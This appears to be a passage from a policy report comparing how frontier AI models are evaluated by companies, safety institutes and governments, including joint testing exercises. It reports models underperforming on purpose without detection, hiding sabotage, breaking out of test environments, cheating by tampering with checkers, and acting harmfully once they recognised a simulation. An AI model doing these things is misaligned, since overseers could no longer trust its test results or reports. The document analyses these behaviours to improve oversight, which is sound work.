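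To locate the limits, OpenAI would use perplexity along with other tests. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text:

perplexity = *P*<sup>−1/*N*</sup>

*P* is the probability the model gives the whole text, and *N* is the number of pieces the model divides it into. A lower perplexity is better. Suppose two companies' models both give a page a probability of 2<sup>−600</sup>. The first model divides the page into 120 pieces and has a perplexity of 2<sup>5</sup>, or 32. The second divides it into 150 pieces and has a perplexity of 2<sup>4</sup>, or 16. The second looks better, though both predicted the page equally well.

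Dividing by the number of letters instead would remove this difference, but the companies would still have to use the same text and keep it out of their training data. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published figures, because they come from its internal code.

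Unlike the Western schemes, China's framework treats illegal and harmful content as a safety risk. To pass China's standards for public AI services, a model must give answers that reviewers find acceptable in at least 90% of a sample, and it must refuse at least 95% of the test questions that it should refuse. Unacceptable content includes attacks on socialist core values. These thresholds are among the easiest to check in any of these texts, but they are probably the ones that democratic governments would be least willing to adopt. An agreement between China and the United States would have to leave content control to each country.

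### GPT-6 Astra under each scheme

In 2026 OpenAI published enough about one model, GPT-6 Astra, to judge it against these schemes. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out Critical ability in hacking, and it confirmed the rating on 1 September.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the material in training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently in V8, the engine that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. On this test, Astra took control far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led trials, it also broke out of a hardened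 browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

OpenAI's threshold requires attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems", or novel attacks from start to finish given only a general goal. Another evaluator might not count a browser and an operating system as "many", though both are important. OpenAI rated Astra High in biology and chemistry, according to Notebookcheck.

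OpenAI released the model two days after confirming its Critical rating. Its policy allowed this because it requires a halt only until safeguards are adequate, and OpenAI judged that they now were. It had paused some training for two weeks, and it limited access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities. The new monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI was already rewriting its main policy in August, so a later model may face different thresholds.

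In tests with cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. This is a large improvement, but if attempts were independent, an attacker with 20 such jailbreaks would have about an 83% chance of getting at least one past the model. Separate classifiers might still stop the attacker. According to the forum post on OpenAI's policy, it is "very unclear" how much assurance the company's misuse safeguards must provide, so an outsider can't tell whether 91.5% was good enough.

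| Scheme | What it would require of Astra | What outsiders can't determine |
|---|---|---|
| EU code | A report to the AI Office and a finding that the risk is acceptable | Whether the AI Office agrees with OpenAI |
| California | A published framework, a report at release and notice of critical safety incidents | Whether Astra is safe enough to sell, since the act sets no test for that |
| New York | Similar duties from January 2027 | The same |
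| US order | Nothing compulsory | Any classified result |
| China's framework | A risk grade, and content tests for a public service in China | The grade and the content scores |
| Shanghai framework | Suspension if it is past a red line | Whether the laboratory's tests would put it there |
| OpenAI | Safeguards during development and before release | Whether another evaluator would find them sufficient |
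| Anthropic | Stronger safeguards if it reaches CB-1 | Whether a High rating in biology would count as CB-1 |
| Google DeepMind | A safety case review if it reaches a critical level | Whether Google's tests would place it there |

Loss of control is harder to judge, even by OpenAI's own definition. Tier 2 in its framework for regulators includes a model that can "reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when researchers pushed Astra to evade their monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected and could sometimes hide sabotage. The undetected underperformance seems to fit Tier 2, but hiding sabotage only sometimes isn't reliable evasion, and the overview doesn't assign a tier.

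Other results concern how Astra behaved when nobody had told it to evade anything. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks with a tempting chance to break into the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to break in during 56% of the tests, and Astra never tried. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that not failing such tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable elsewhere. A regime that set its threshold by ability would rely on the earlier group of results, while one that set it by behaviour would give more weight to these.

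Governments can also punish a developer without deciding whether a model crossed any of these thresholds. In November, California sued OpenAI over a July incident in which its models, which did not include Astra, broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The state's allegations include public nuisance and unfair business practices (L.A. Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta's office accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). A court could rule on that accusation without deciding how good at hacking a model must be to be too dangerous.

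That same month, OpenAI agreed to give four outside evaluators access to its laboratories, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. They may see some unreleased models, training data and source code, depending on the evaluation. This is deeper access than California's act requires, but it depends on agreements between companies, so a foreign government has no right to it.

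### Comparison with risk standards

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares international risk management standards with the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta, chosen because their policies were among the oldest and most established. It identifies what the policies and the standards each lacked at every stage of risk management, from assigning responsibility to dealing with the risk that remains.

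The companies' frameworks had concrete features that the standards lacked, such as capability thresholds and events that trigger new tests. But the companies often didn't explain why they set a threshold where they did, or how a test result related to the likelihood and severity of harm. Under the standards, a company might estimate that a model raises the yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people from 1% to 3%, which would raise expected deaths from 10 to 30 a year. A score of 44% on a set of practice networks doesn't measure the chance of an attack or the number of deaths, so someone has to work out how the score relates to both.

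Ziosi and colleagues want future standards to require that connection and to make the tiers consistent enough to compare. They also want companies to specify in advance what each result could lead to, such as stronger mitigations or a stop to development. They criticise existing standards as abstract and slow to change, since ISO normally reviews its standards every five years. Several of these researchers work for organisations that write or promote standards, which may incline them to see standards as part of the answer. The companies have revised their policies since the study.

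Their comparison, like Khan's, covers only documents, so it can't show whether the same words lead to the same tests. Two laboratories could both adopt OpenAI's sentence about "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices. One might let ten students question the model for an afternoon and then mark their written plans, while the other might give a hundred students several weeks in a real laboratory, and the two could easily reach opposite verdicts. Only tests of the same model by different evaluators can show how large the difference is in practice.

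In June 2026 INCITS, an American committee that writes information technology standards by consensus, began work on a formal standard for frontier AI. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited industry, government, academics and civil society to join the project, INCITS 594202x, "Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI". The project covers risk management from start to finish, for risks such as cybersecurity and biological threats. The director of the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry association, supports the project and was due to lead a session on it that July with experts from Microsoft, NIST and the University of California, Berkeley.

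INCITS also represents the United States on the joint ISO and IEC committee for information technology, so a finished American standard would have an established route to becoming an international one, as the Orange Book's successors did. The project's title suggests a common procedure for managing risk. Governments would accept that more easily than a common limit on what a model may do. The procedure could require every developer to justify its thresholds and still allow one to set a threshold of 50% and another 80%.

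## Joint testing and whether evaluators reach the same result

Evaluators can get different results even on very simple tests. In autumn 2024 three government institutes gave one AI model the same school mathematics problems and got scores that differed by more than six percentage points. The institutes found the cause within weeks by reading each other's code. That exercise and later ones are the closest thing to experiments on whether evaluators in different countries get the same result.

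### The International Network

The three institutes were working for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China isn't a member. At a meeting in San Diego in 2025, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United Kingdom became its coordinator for 2026. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the network's new focus to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

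The joint work of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes was about methods from the start, even before the network dropped "Safety" from its name. In a joint statement in November 2024, the network asked for risk assessments that outside evaluators could replicate.

### One model and three scores

The Singaporean, British and American institutes ran the pilot (the American one has since become CAISI). They tested Llama-3.1 405B, a model from Meta with published weights, so none of them needed the developer's permission. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives their results on two public benchmarks:

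| | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics), % correct | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 96.4 ± 0.5 |
| SQuAD2.0 (reading), F1 score | 77.5 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

In the mathematics test, all three teams showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore and the United States used the same eight. The teams then shared their code and logs and found two causes for the gap. They had set different limits on the length of the model's answers, and their programs extracted the final answer in different ways. A program written to find a bare number at the end, for instance, may mark "18 eggs are left" as wrong.

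The reading test includes questions that the passage doesn't answer, to see whether the model makes something up. F1 combines precision (how much of what the model gave is right) with recall (how much of the right answer it gave):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An answer that contains every correct word and an equal number of wrong ones has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.67, or 67 on the scale in the table. The teams deliberately gave the model different instructions. The British and Singaporean teams kept theirs basic, while the American team asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time writing detailed instructions for this test. The American score was 9.4 points higher than the British one. If the pass mark had been 80, the model would have passed the American team's test and failed the other two.

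The stated margins of error were far too small to cover that gap. They account for chance, such as which questions happen to be in the test, but not for the evaluator's choices. A government that read only "73.3 ± 0.4" would have badly misjudged what the model could do.

The institutes chose both benchmarks to study the testing process, and acknowledged that the benchmarks were probably too easy for the model. The pilot is therefore no evidence of whether the three would agree when testing for a dangerous ability. It does suggest that they would disagree at first on a harder test, because a harder test leaves more for evaluators to decide.

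### Ten languages and many graders

The second exercise, published for the Paris summit of February 2025, tested whether models' mitigations worked equally well in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes it in full. Singapore ran two models with published weights, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, on more than 6,000 newly translated prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Japan and Australia repeated the tests in Japanese and Mandarin with the same settings on slightly different computing set-ups. A third model graded the answers, then people from the member institutes graded them again.

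Human graders found one model's answers acceptable 85.1% of the time on average and the other's 73.7%. The AI judge disagreed with the human graders on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. In one set of 400 Japanese answers, the judge marked 41 as unacceptable. The human graders rejected the same 41 and another 40, which lowered the acceptance rate from about 90% to about 80%. The judge often accepted answers that opened with a warning but still gave the harmful information. In a French test, a model had instructions to keep the password "Delta012" secret. It replied that it couldn't reveal the password but that it wasn't "Delta012", and the judge ruled that it had kept the secret.

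Human graders also disagreed with one another. When asked how a rogue agent might disable copyright protection, a model gave similar answers in English and French, but the English grader thought the answer was too vague to act on, while the French grader thought it was detailed enough. More than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages came from differences in what the models wrote, so differences between graders could explain less than a fifth.

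Translation and national law changed what some of the prompts tested. In Malay, a prompt about how to "forge" handwriting became one about how to "copy" it. Another prompt tested whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but the Canadian graders pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. Two honest institutes could give the same answer opposite grades because their countries' laws differ.

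AI judges are attractive because people can't read hundreds of thousands of answers, but other research also finds them inconsistent. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) cites a study by Fu and Liu in which judges graded the same content in different languages. Their average agreement was about 0.3, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

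*Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, also summarises the cybersecurity half of the exercise. Britain ran Mistral Large on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking tasks, and on an internal French benchmark of 13,000 prompts, with ten attempts at each. Other members analysed the logs using Inspect, Britain's open-source testing software. Agreeing on the prompts and software beforehand saved much of the time the pilot had spent reconciling results. However, because Britain ran both benchmarks, the exercise did not show whether a second institute would have got the same scores.

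### Agents and faulty tests

The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents, which are models that plan and use software tools to complete a task. Every member except the United States took part, nine in all, though CAISI had written the version of Cybench they used. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account.

Singapore led tests of fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages. Two anonymised models acted as agents on 156 tasks in each language. To pass, an agent had to refuse a criminal request, ignore harmful instructions planted in a file or website, or complete a risky but innocent task safely. Model A passed about 46% of the time on average and Model B about 23%. With 156 tasks, a 46% pass rate in any one language has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. Two other models acted as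 judges, and their verdicts differed from people's in roughly 23% and 28% of cases, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*.

A pass didn't always mean a model was safer. On tasks with sensitive information, Model B passed 8 percentage points more often in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team suspected the model was just worse at following planted instructions in Farsi, and expected models to become less safe in that language as they became more capable. The French team objected to the overall pass rate because it combined three kinds of task in which "success" meant different things.

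For the hacking tests, Britain, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two open models, E and F, on Cybench and on Intercode, a set of 79 easier tasks. All three started with ten attempts per task, the same software tools, the same temperature (how randomly a model picks its words) and a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes). Each then changed one setting at a time.

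Most of the changes made little difference. Changing the instructions or removing one of the tools had no significant effect on success. Doubling the token limit hardly helped, even though Model E had reached the original limit in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts. The choice of benchmark mattered far more. In one comparison, Model E succeeded in 67.5% of attempts on Intercode and 10.5% on Cybench, so if an institute used only one of them, its estimate of the model's hacking ability would depend heavily on which it chose.

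The scoring rule could matter almost as much. On 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks, Model F succeeded in some of its ten attempts and failed in others. An institute that counted a task as solved after one success would credit the model with all 45, while one that required success on every attempt would credit it with none. Their scores would differ by 57 percentage points on the same data.

Some of the tests were also broken. The instructions for one task called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", and four of ten attempts failed because of it. In another task, neither agent could download a file it needed, and both failed every time. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. Suppose a model fails 300 of 790 attempts and 120 of those failures involve a fault. An institute that keeps every attempt would report a success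 rate of 62%, while one that discards the faulty attempts would report 73%.

Mistakes can also enter in the write-up. In the main analysis, Model E did worse at higher temperatures and Model F was unaffected. The list of key findings reverses the two models, and UK AISI's summary repeats the list. A reader choosing settings for either model would have to check the data to see which version is right.

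For now, smaller exercises have replaced the larger Network ones. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) appears alongside a joint evaluation in which the Singaporean and Korean institutes tested whether agents can do routine work without leaking data.

### What the members agreed on in 2026

The members turned this experience into a list of eight points in February 2026. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets them out. Evaluators should:

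- state what an evaluation is for before they design it
- describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test
- decide whether they want a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use, and elicit accordingly
- check the quality of the results, for example by reading transcripts
- report each evaluation separately
- make the main findings clear to non-specialists
- state uncertainty and make tests realistic
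- consider different languages and cultures.

The third point would have explained the gap in the reading test, since the American team was trying to get the best performance and the other two teams used a simpler set-up. But an evaluator could follow all eight points and still choose its own budget, tasks and scoring rule. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* also presents the points as practices for automated evaluations, which are only part of the institutes' work.

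The members left five questions open: whether an evaluation should start from a theory of how the measured ability could cause harm, what evaluators should do first when money and staff are short, what they should publish or withhold, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test a whole AI system rather than only the model inside it. The questions about theories of harm and publication could easily divide governments, because the first affects how a score relates to a threshold and the second affects how much outsiders can check.

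In July 2026 the Network met in Seoul and completed its first best-practice document for third-party evaluators, NAAIMES (2026), which builds on NIST's earlier guidance, AI 800-2. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), it covers how to choose objectives and benchmarks, keep results comparable, improve elicitation step by step, and run tests with proper logs and debugging. The section on comparability covers both causes of the problems in the pilot, the settings used to generate answers and the rules used to score them.

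The Australian government's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) explains that the guidance applies to tests that score each answer without direct human judgement, often with another model as the grader. These tests are the easiest to repeat in another country, but they are also the kind in which the AI judges had often differed from people. The guidance does not cover tests in which experts spend weeks trying to break a system, or novices try to plan a biological experiment with a model's help.

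Three members published papers on the open questions. Singapore's covered testing whole systems. France's advised evaluators to ask first which decision a test would inform and what result would change it. Canada's paper, *What information should AI evaluators share?* from ISED, argued that evaluators should be as open as possible about purpose and method but could withhold dangerous data and details of jailbreaks. That is reasonable, though it means outsiders will learn less about the most important tests than about the others. The members plan to write guidance on agents next.

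### Cheating and test software

Scoring choices can change frontier models' results much more than they did in the Network's exercises. METR, a non-profit evaluator, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task the model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR's 2026 estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated attempts in which the model cheated. A model cheats when it gets a passing score without doing the work, for example by finding the expected answers or tampering with the program that checks them.

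The range is so wide because the time horizon comes from a curve fitted to success rates on tasks of different lengths. A common choice is a logistic curve:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* log<sub>2</sub>(*t*)

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours, and *a* and *b* are the numbers to estimate. The time horizon is the value of *t* at which *p* is one half. An imaginary model that completes 80% of 4-hour tasks and 40% of 16-hour tasks without cheating would have a time horizon of about 12 hours. If it also cheated on another 10% of the 4-hour tasks and 40% of the 16-hour tasks, and the evaluator counted those as successes, the rates would become 90% and 80%. The curve would then be much flatter, and the time horizon would rise to about 171 hours, more than ten times the length of any task in the test.

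Neither rule for scoring cheating is clearly right. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do, while counting it as failure may underrate a model that could have done the tasks honestly. In a hacking test, finding an unexpected route around the rules may be the ability that evaluators are looking for. METR didn't regard its figures as robust, but the model would have fallen well below an international threshold of 100 hours if cheating counted as failure, and far above it if cheating counted as success.

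GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 varied because of the test software. In this benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, a model explores unfamiliar game-like environments and must work out what to do. A program called a harness shows the model each new state and passes its actions back to the environment. On the same day in September 2026, Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used context-management features designed by OpenAI. These features control what a model keeps from earlier steps of a long task. A model that loses track of what it has already tried may explore the same dead end again, even if it is able to solve the puzzle.

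ARC Prize treats the standard harness as the fair way to compare models from different companies. For a safety test, the higher score is probably the better guide, because a skilled user could build similar software. But to get that score, an evaluator would need the developer's help or a lot of engineering time, and a foreign institute might have neither.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluators could agree on everything so far and still get different results if the model behaved differently in their two test environments. In the third Network exercise, some agents identified their environment as a simulation. One applied for a US social security number with a made-up identity, then advised that such simulations be used "responsibly and ethically". Among the English tasks, Seah and colleagues found at least two cases of agents identifying the simulation for Model A and five for Model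 B. This was partly because some tools were unrealistic, such as a simulated GitHub, the code-sharing site, that didn't accept ordinary search commands.

Those agents did something harmful because they thought it wasn't real, so the test may have made them look less safe than they are. The more common worry is that a model will behave better when it knows someone is watching, or hide an ability, as Astra could when OpenAI's researchers pushed it to.

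Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests when it recognises that it is being tested and 70% when it doesn't. Two institutes test it with the same requests and scoring rule. The first uses crude simulations, which the model recognises as tests 90% of the time, and measures a refusal rate of 92.5%. The second uses realistic simulations, which the model recognises 20% of the time, and measures 75%, so the model looks safer in the cruder test.

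Evaluators can read the model's reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, and report scores for those attempts separately. This method misses any suspicion that the model doesn't write down. If two institutes shared their test environments, the model would at least see the same clues at both, but both sets of results could then be wrong by the same amount.

### Requirements for a useful comparison

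To check whether their results are interchangeable, two institutes first need to test the same model. If the weights are published, they can confirm this by comparing digital fingerprints. Otherwise, the developer has to guarantee that both are using the same version, with the same mitigations on or off. The pilot also listed quantization among the details that can matter. Quantization stores a model's weights less precisely so that the model costs less to run, and it can slightly change the answers.

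The two institutes would also need the same elicitation budget. It should cover staff time as well as tokens and attempts, since the Americans got their higher reading score partly by working longer on the instructions. Running the test twice would help. In the first run, both institutes would use identical instructions and software, so any gap beyond chance would point to a mistake. In the second, each would get the best result it could within the budget, and a gap would show how much their skill differed.

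Institutes that set different token limits can still compare results if they record how many tokens each attempt used. In the agents exercise, analysts calculated what the scores would have been at limits from 10,000 to 5 million tokens by counting only the successes that fell within each limit. If one institute had stopped at 150,000 tokens and another at a million, they could compare their scores at 150,000. The method is imperfect because a model may work differently when told its limit is low.

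The institutes should settle the scoring rule before they see any results. It has to specify how to treat cheating, broken tasks, partial success and disagreements between an AI judge and a person. The pilot teams discussed registering such plans in advance. Each institute should also submit its score before seeing the other's. In the pilot, the teams searched for errors because their mathematics scores differed. If two institutes make the same mistake, or quietly adjust their work until the scores match, nobody will have that reason to search for errors.

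Finally, they need enough tasks to tell a real difference from chance. If each institute builds its own set and the model succeeds about half the time, a margin of error of 5 percentage points on the difference between their scores requires about 770 tasks each:

*n* = 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × (1.96 / 0.05)<sup>2</sup> ≈ 768

If both use the same tasks, only those on which they get different results add to the error. With different results on 10% of the tasks, and the disagreements divided evenly, they need far fewer:

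*n* = 0.1 × (1.96 / 0.05)<sup>2</sup> ≈ 154

Sharing tasks cuts the work by about four-fifths, but each institute then has to trust the other with its held-out tests. The reported uncertainty should also include the range of scores from reasonable alternative instructions and scoring rules. For the reading test, that range was more than ten times as wide as the margins the institutes reported.

### Friendly institutes and rivals

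The Network's members had good reason to cooperate. Singapore gained nothing from a low score for an American model, and nobody's product was at risk. The 2025 summary warned against treating the results as evidence of whether a model was fit for release. Under those conditions, institutes that shared their code could find their mistakes and bring their mathematics scores to within 1.6 points of each other. France also let Britain use an internal benchmark, so allies will share at least some unpublished tests.

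Rivals would have more trouble even if both were honest, because sharing code and logs shows the other side how you test. A government that wanted its leading company's model to look harmless could use plain instructions, as the British team did in the reading test, and call that a neutral method. A detailed common protocol would make that harder to defend, since a ten-point gap is suspicious when both sides have promised to use the same instructions, budget and scoring rule.

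Foreign evaluators could check some results themselves. When a Chinese developer publishes a model's weights, CAISI or UK AISI can download the model and repeat the test. If a model is available only as an online service, they can test it after release with its mitigations on. They can't test a model that a company uses only internally, or repeat a classified test they haven't seen. If a rival country's institute matched everyone else's scores on public models, that would be good evidence that it is competent, but it wouldn't show whether the institute reports honestly on its own country's unreleased models.

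## Whether a national body exists to be followed

The United States does not yet have the testing body that Hassabis proposed. At the start of December 2026, it has a small government centre that tests models when developers agree, a federal testing framework that few outsiders have seen, and a voluntary accord on how six companies manage their own risks. Three developers are also planning an industry authority. In June, the US government used an export order to take a model away from users around the world, without any published test.

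### CAISI and the June order

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and the Trump administration renamed it CAISI in June 2025. It belongs to NIST, which writes measurement standards and doesn't regulate companies. The Commerce Department made CAISI the industry's main contact in government for testing. It asked the centre to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons, and to assess foreign models as well as American ones. CAISI's agreements with developers are voluntary. It signed the first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024 under its old name.

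*Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way that argues for compulsory testing, puts CAISI's budget at $15 million. A developer with a research budget of $1 billion a year would spend that in less than six days. Sexton and the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute both want Congress to give CAISI at least $100 million a year, so the view that it is too small isn't confined to one party. CAISI may be able to do more than its budget suggests, since it can ask intelligence agencies for help that a private evaluator couldn't get. In July, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported that NIST had announced a platform that will grade models in selected areas on "exclusive data". If developers can't see the data, this would be a modest version of the held-out tests that Hassabis wants.

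President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to create a voluntary framework for testing before release. Developers may give the government access to a frontier model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out compulsory licences, permits or clearance, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was final, but it didn't disclose the document, the measurements or the starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The tests concern hacking, according to Stanciuc (2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The White House had still not published the framework on 10 September, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.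 Close allies may have seen it privately. Other governments know one of the dangers it covers and the length of the access period, but not the threshold or the method, so they have very little to copy.

### A stalled regulator and a voluntary accord

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic initially wanted a public-private body under federal oversight, much as Hassabis had suggested, and the White House drafted an executive order. The draft stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly objected, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, attributes the failure to a lack of support inside the administration. Both accounts could be true, since officials may have listened to the two executives.

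The White House then told the three companies to reach a consensus within the industry before the government would get involved. If "industry" included Meta and Nvidia, the two objectors could block a regulator by continuing to object.

On 29 September Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Meta and Nvidia signed it even though their chief executives had opposed a regulator. The accord could improve how a company handles its own risks. But a foreign government that knew a developer had an auditor and a board committee would still not know what the developer's newest model could do.

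Five days later Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". It will consult AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers, and public interest and religious groups, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton chaired the SEC, which supervises FINRA, during Trump's first term, so he knows that arrangement firsthand. It is unclear whether he wants a similar one for AI. The next president could easily close the task force, since it rests on this president's word.

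### The industry's planned authority

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information reported that the three companies tentatively planned to call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) and launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They do not appear to have launched it by the start of December.

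SAFA would support outside organisations that test models before release, and write guidelines for reporting safety and security incidents. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* adds that SAFA would define what the laboratories' voluntary safety commitments mean in practice, and decide what qualifications an independent auditor needs. The working group hasn't decided whether SAFA would test models itself. Some members want it to, because they think CAISI lacks the resources to test models thoroughly. Without its own tests, SAFA would have a much narrower role than the body described in Hassabis's essay.

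Reports of the plan call SAFA independent in the sense of independent of the government, but its three founders are also the companies whose models it would judge. Nobody has explained what it could do to a member that broke its rules.

The choice of candidates for its chief executive suggests that the founders want both parties' trust. They included Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to Trump, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. The working group had not yet approached some of the people on its lists. One possible scientific adviser, Paul Christiano, already advises CAISI and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. He is a respected researcher, but appointing him would show how hard it is to find experts with no ties to the companies.

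Meta and many developers of open models would be outside the first round of evaluations. They could still come under SAFA's standards if their models reached a level of capability that SAFA would set. SAFA has not yet settled its membership rules.

### Speed and the charge of protecting incumbents

In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Chris Lehane of OpenAI (2026) argues that the laboratories should write standards now, with or without the government's support, because the most urgent work is monitoring inside the laboratories. Congress has been slow. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by 17 September. An industry body could also pay specialists what they earn elsewhere. If each of the three founders gave SAFA $50 million a year, it would have ten times CAISI's budget. But the founders could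 stop paying if SAFA displeased them, and it would then lose that advantage.

Critics fear that SAFA would become a barrier to entry, especially for developers of open models who had no say in its standards. If a review cost $10 million per model, each one would take 0.1% of a year's revenue at a company that earns $10 billion and 10% at one that earns $100 million. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum said in The Information's report that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by founding an institution that doesn't solve the problem. Bill Gates has also said that self-regulation isn't enough for AI.

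Lehane replies that safety rules should apply to a handful of well-funded laboratories, not to start-ups. He says most open models compete on cost, control and speed rather than at the frontier. He also argues that common rules would reduce the concentration of power, because each laboratory now largely writes its own.

Exempting small companies deals fairly well with the cost of compliance, but not with who sets the minimum score for review. If the founders' models score between 85 and 90 on SAFA's benchmark and an open model scores 70, a minimum score of 65 would put the open model under review. A minimum of 75 would leave it out, and the founders could then advertise theirs as the only reviewed models. Either number might be right on safety grounds, but the founders would have money at stake in the choice. Lehane's argument about power supports public rules more than it supports SAFA.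 He partly accepts this, since he wants industry standards to complement compulsory federal ones.

An industry body without a government supervisor may also be unable to coordinate a slowdown, one of the most useful things Hassabis had in mind, because competition authorities could treat an agreement among rivals to delay their products as collusion.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On 12 June 2026 the US government issued an export control directive that suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Export controls normally restrict what foreigners can obtain, but in practice this one stopped access to Fable 5 worldwide, according to Sexton. The suspension lasted 18 days.

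The restrictions on Fable 5 began after another company found a jailbreak in the model and told administration officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety evaluations. (A *Wall Street Journal* article that Sexton cites identifies the company as Amazon.) When the government lifted the restrictions, it didn't explain why or say what Anthropic had changed to make the model safe.

Sexton suspects favouritism. He says OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar abilities and faced no such order, and Anthropic had fallen out with the Department of War. This is weak evidence of favouritism, because he doesn't claim that anyone reported a comparable jailbreak in GPT-5.5 to the same officials. His complaint about procedure is stronger and doesn't depend on the officials' motives. The government acted without a systematic evaluation showing that Fable 5 was more dangerous than its rivals, and it left no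 public standard for judging the next case.

Users abroad lost access to Fable 5 whether or not their governments had agreed to follow American decisions. A hospital in Brazil that used it to summarise patient records, for example, would have lost it. The United States can therefore already impose a penalty across borders on an American company's model, which is usually the part of a testing regime that countries find hardest to agree on. It could not do this to a Chinese model whose weights are on the internet.

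A foreign government could not have usefully followed the decision, because there was no method to repeat or threshold to adopt. A government that had relied on the earlier American evaluations would have seen other American officials override them. The episode probably gave foreign governments a reason to want their own evaluators, and perhaps a supplier that Washington couldn't cut off.

### Bills before a divided government

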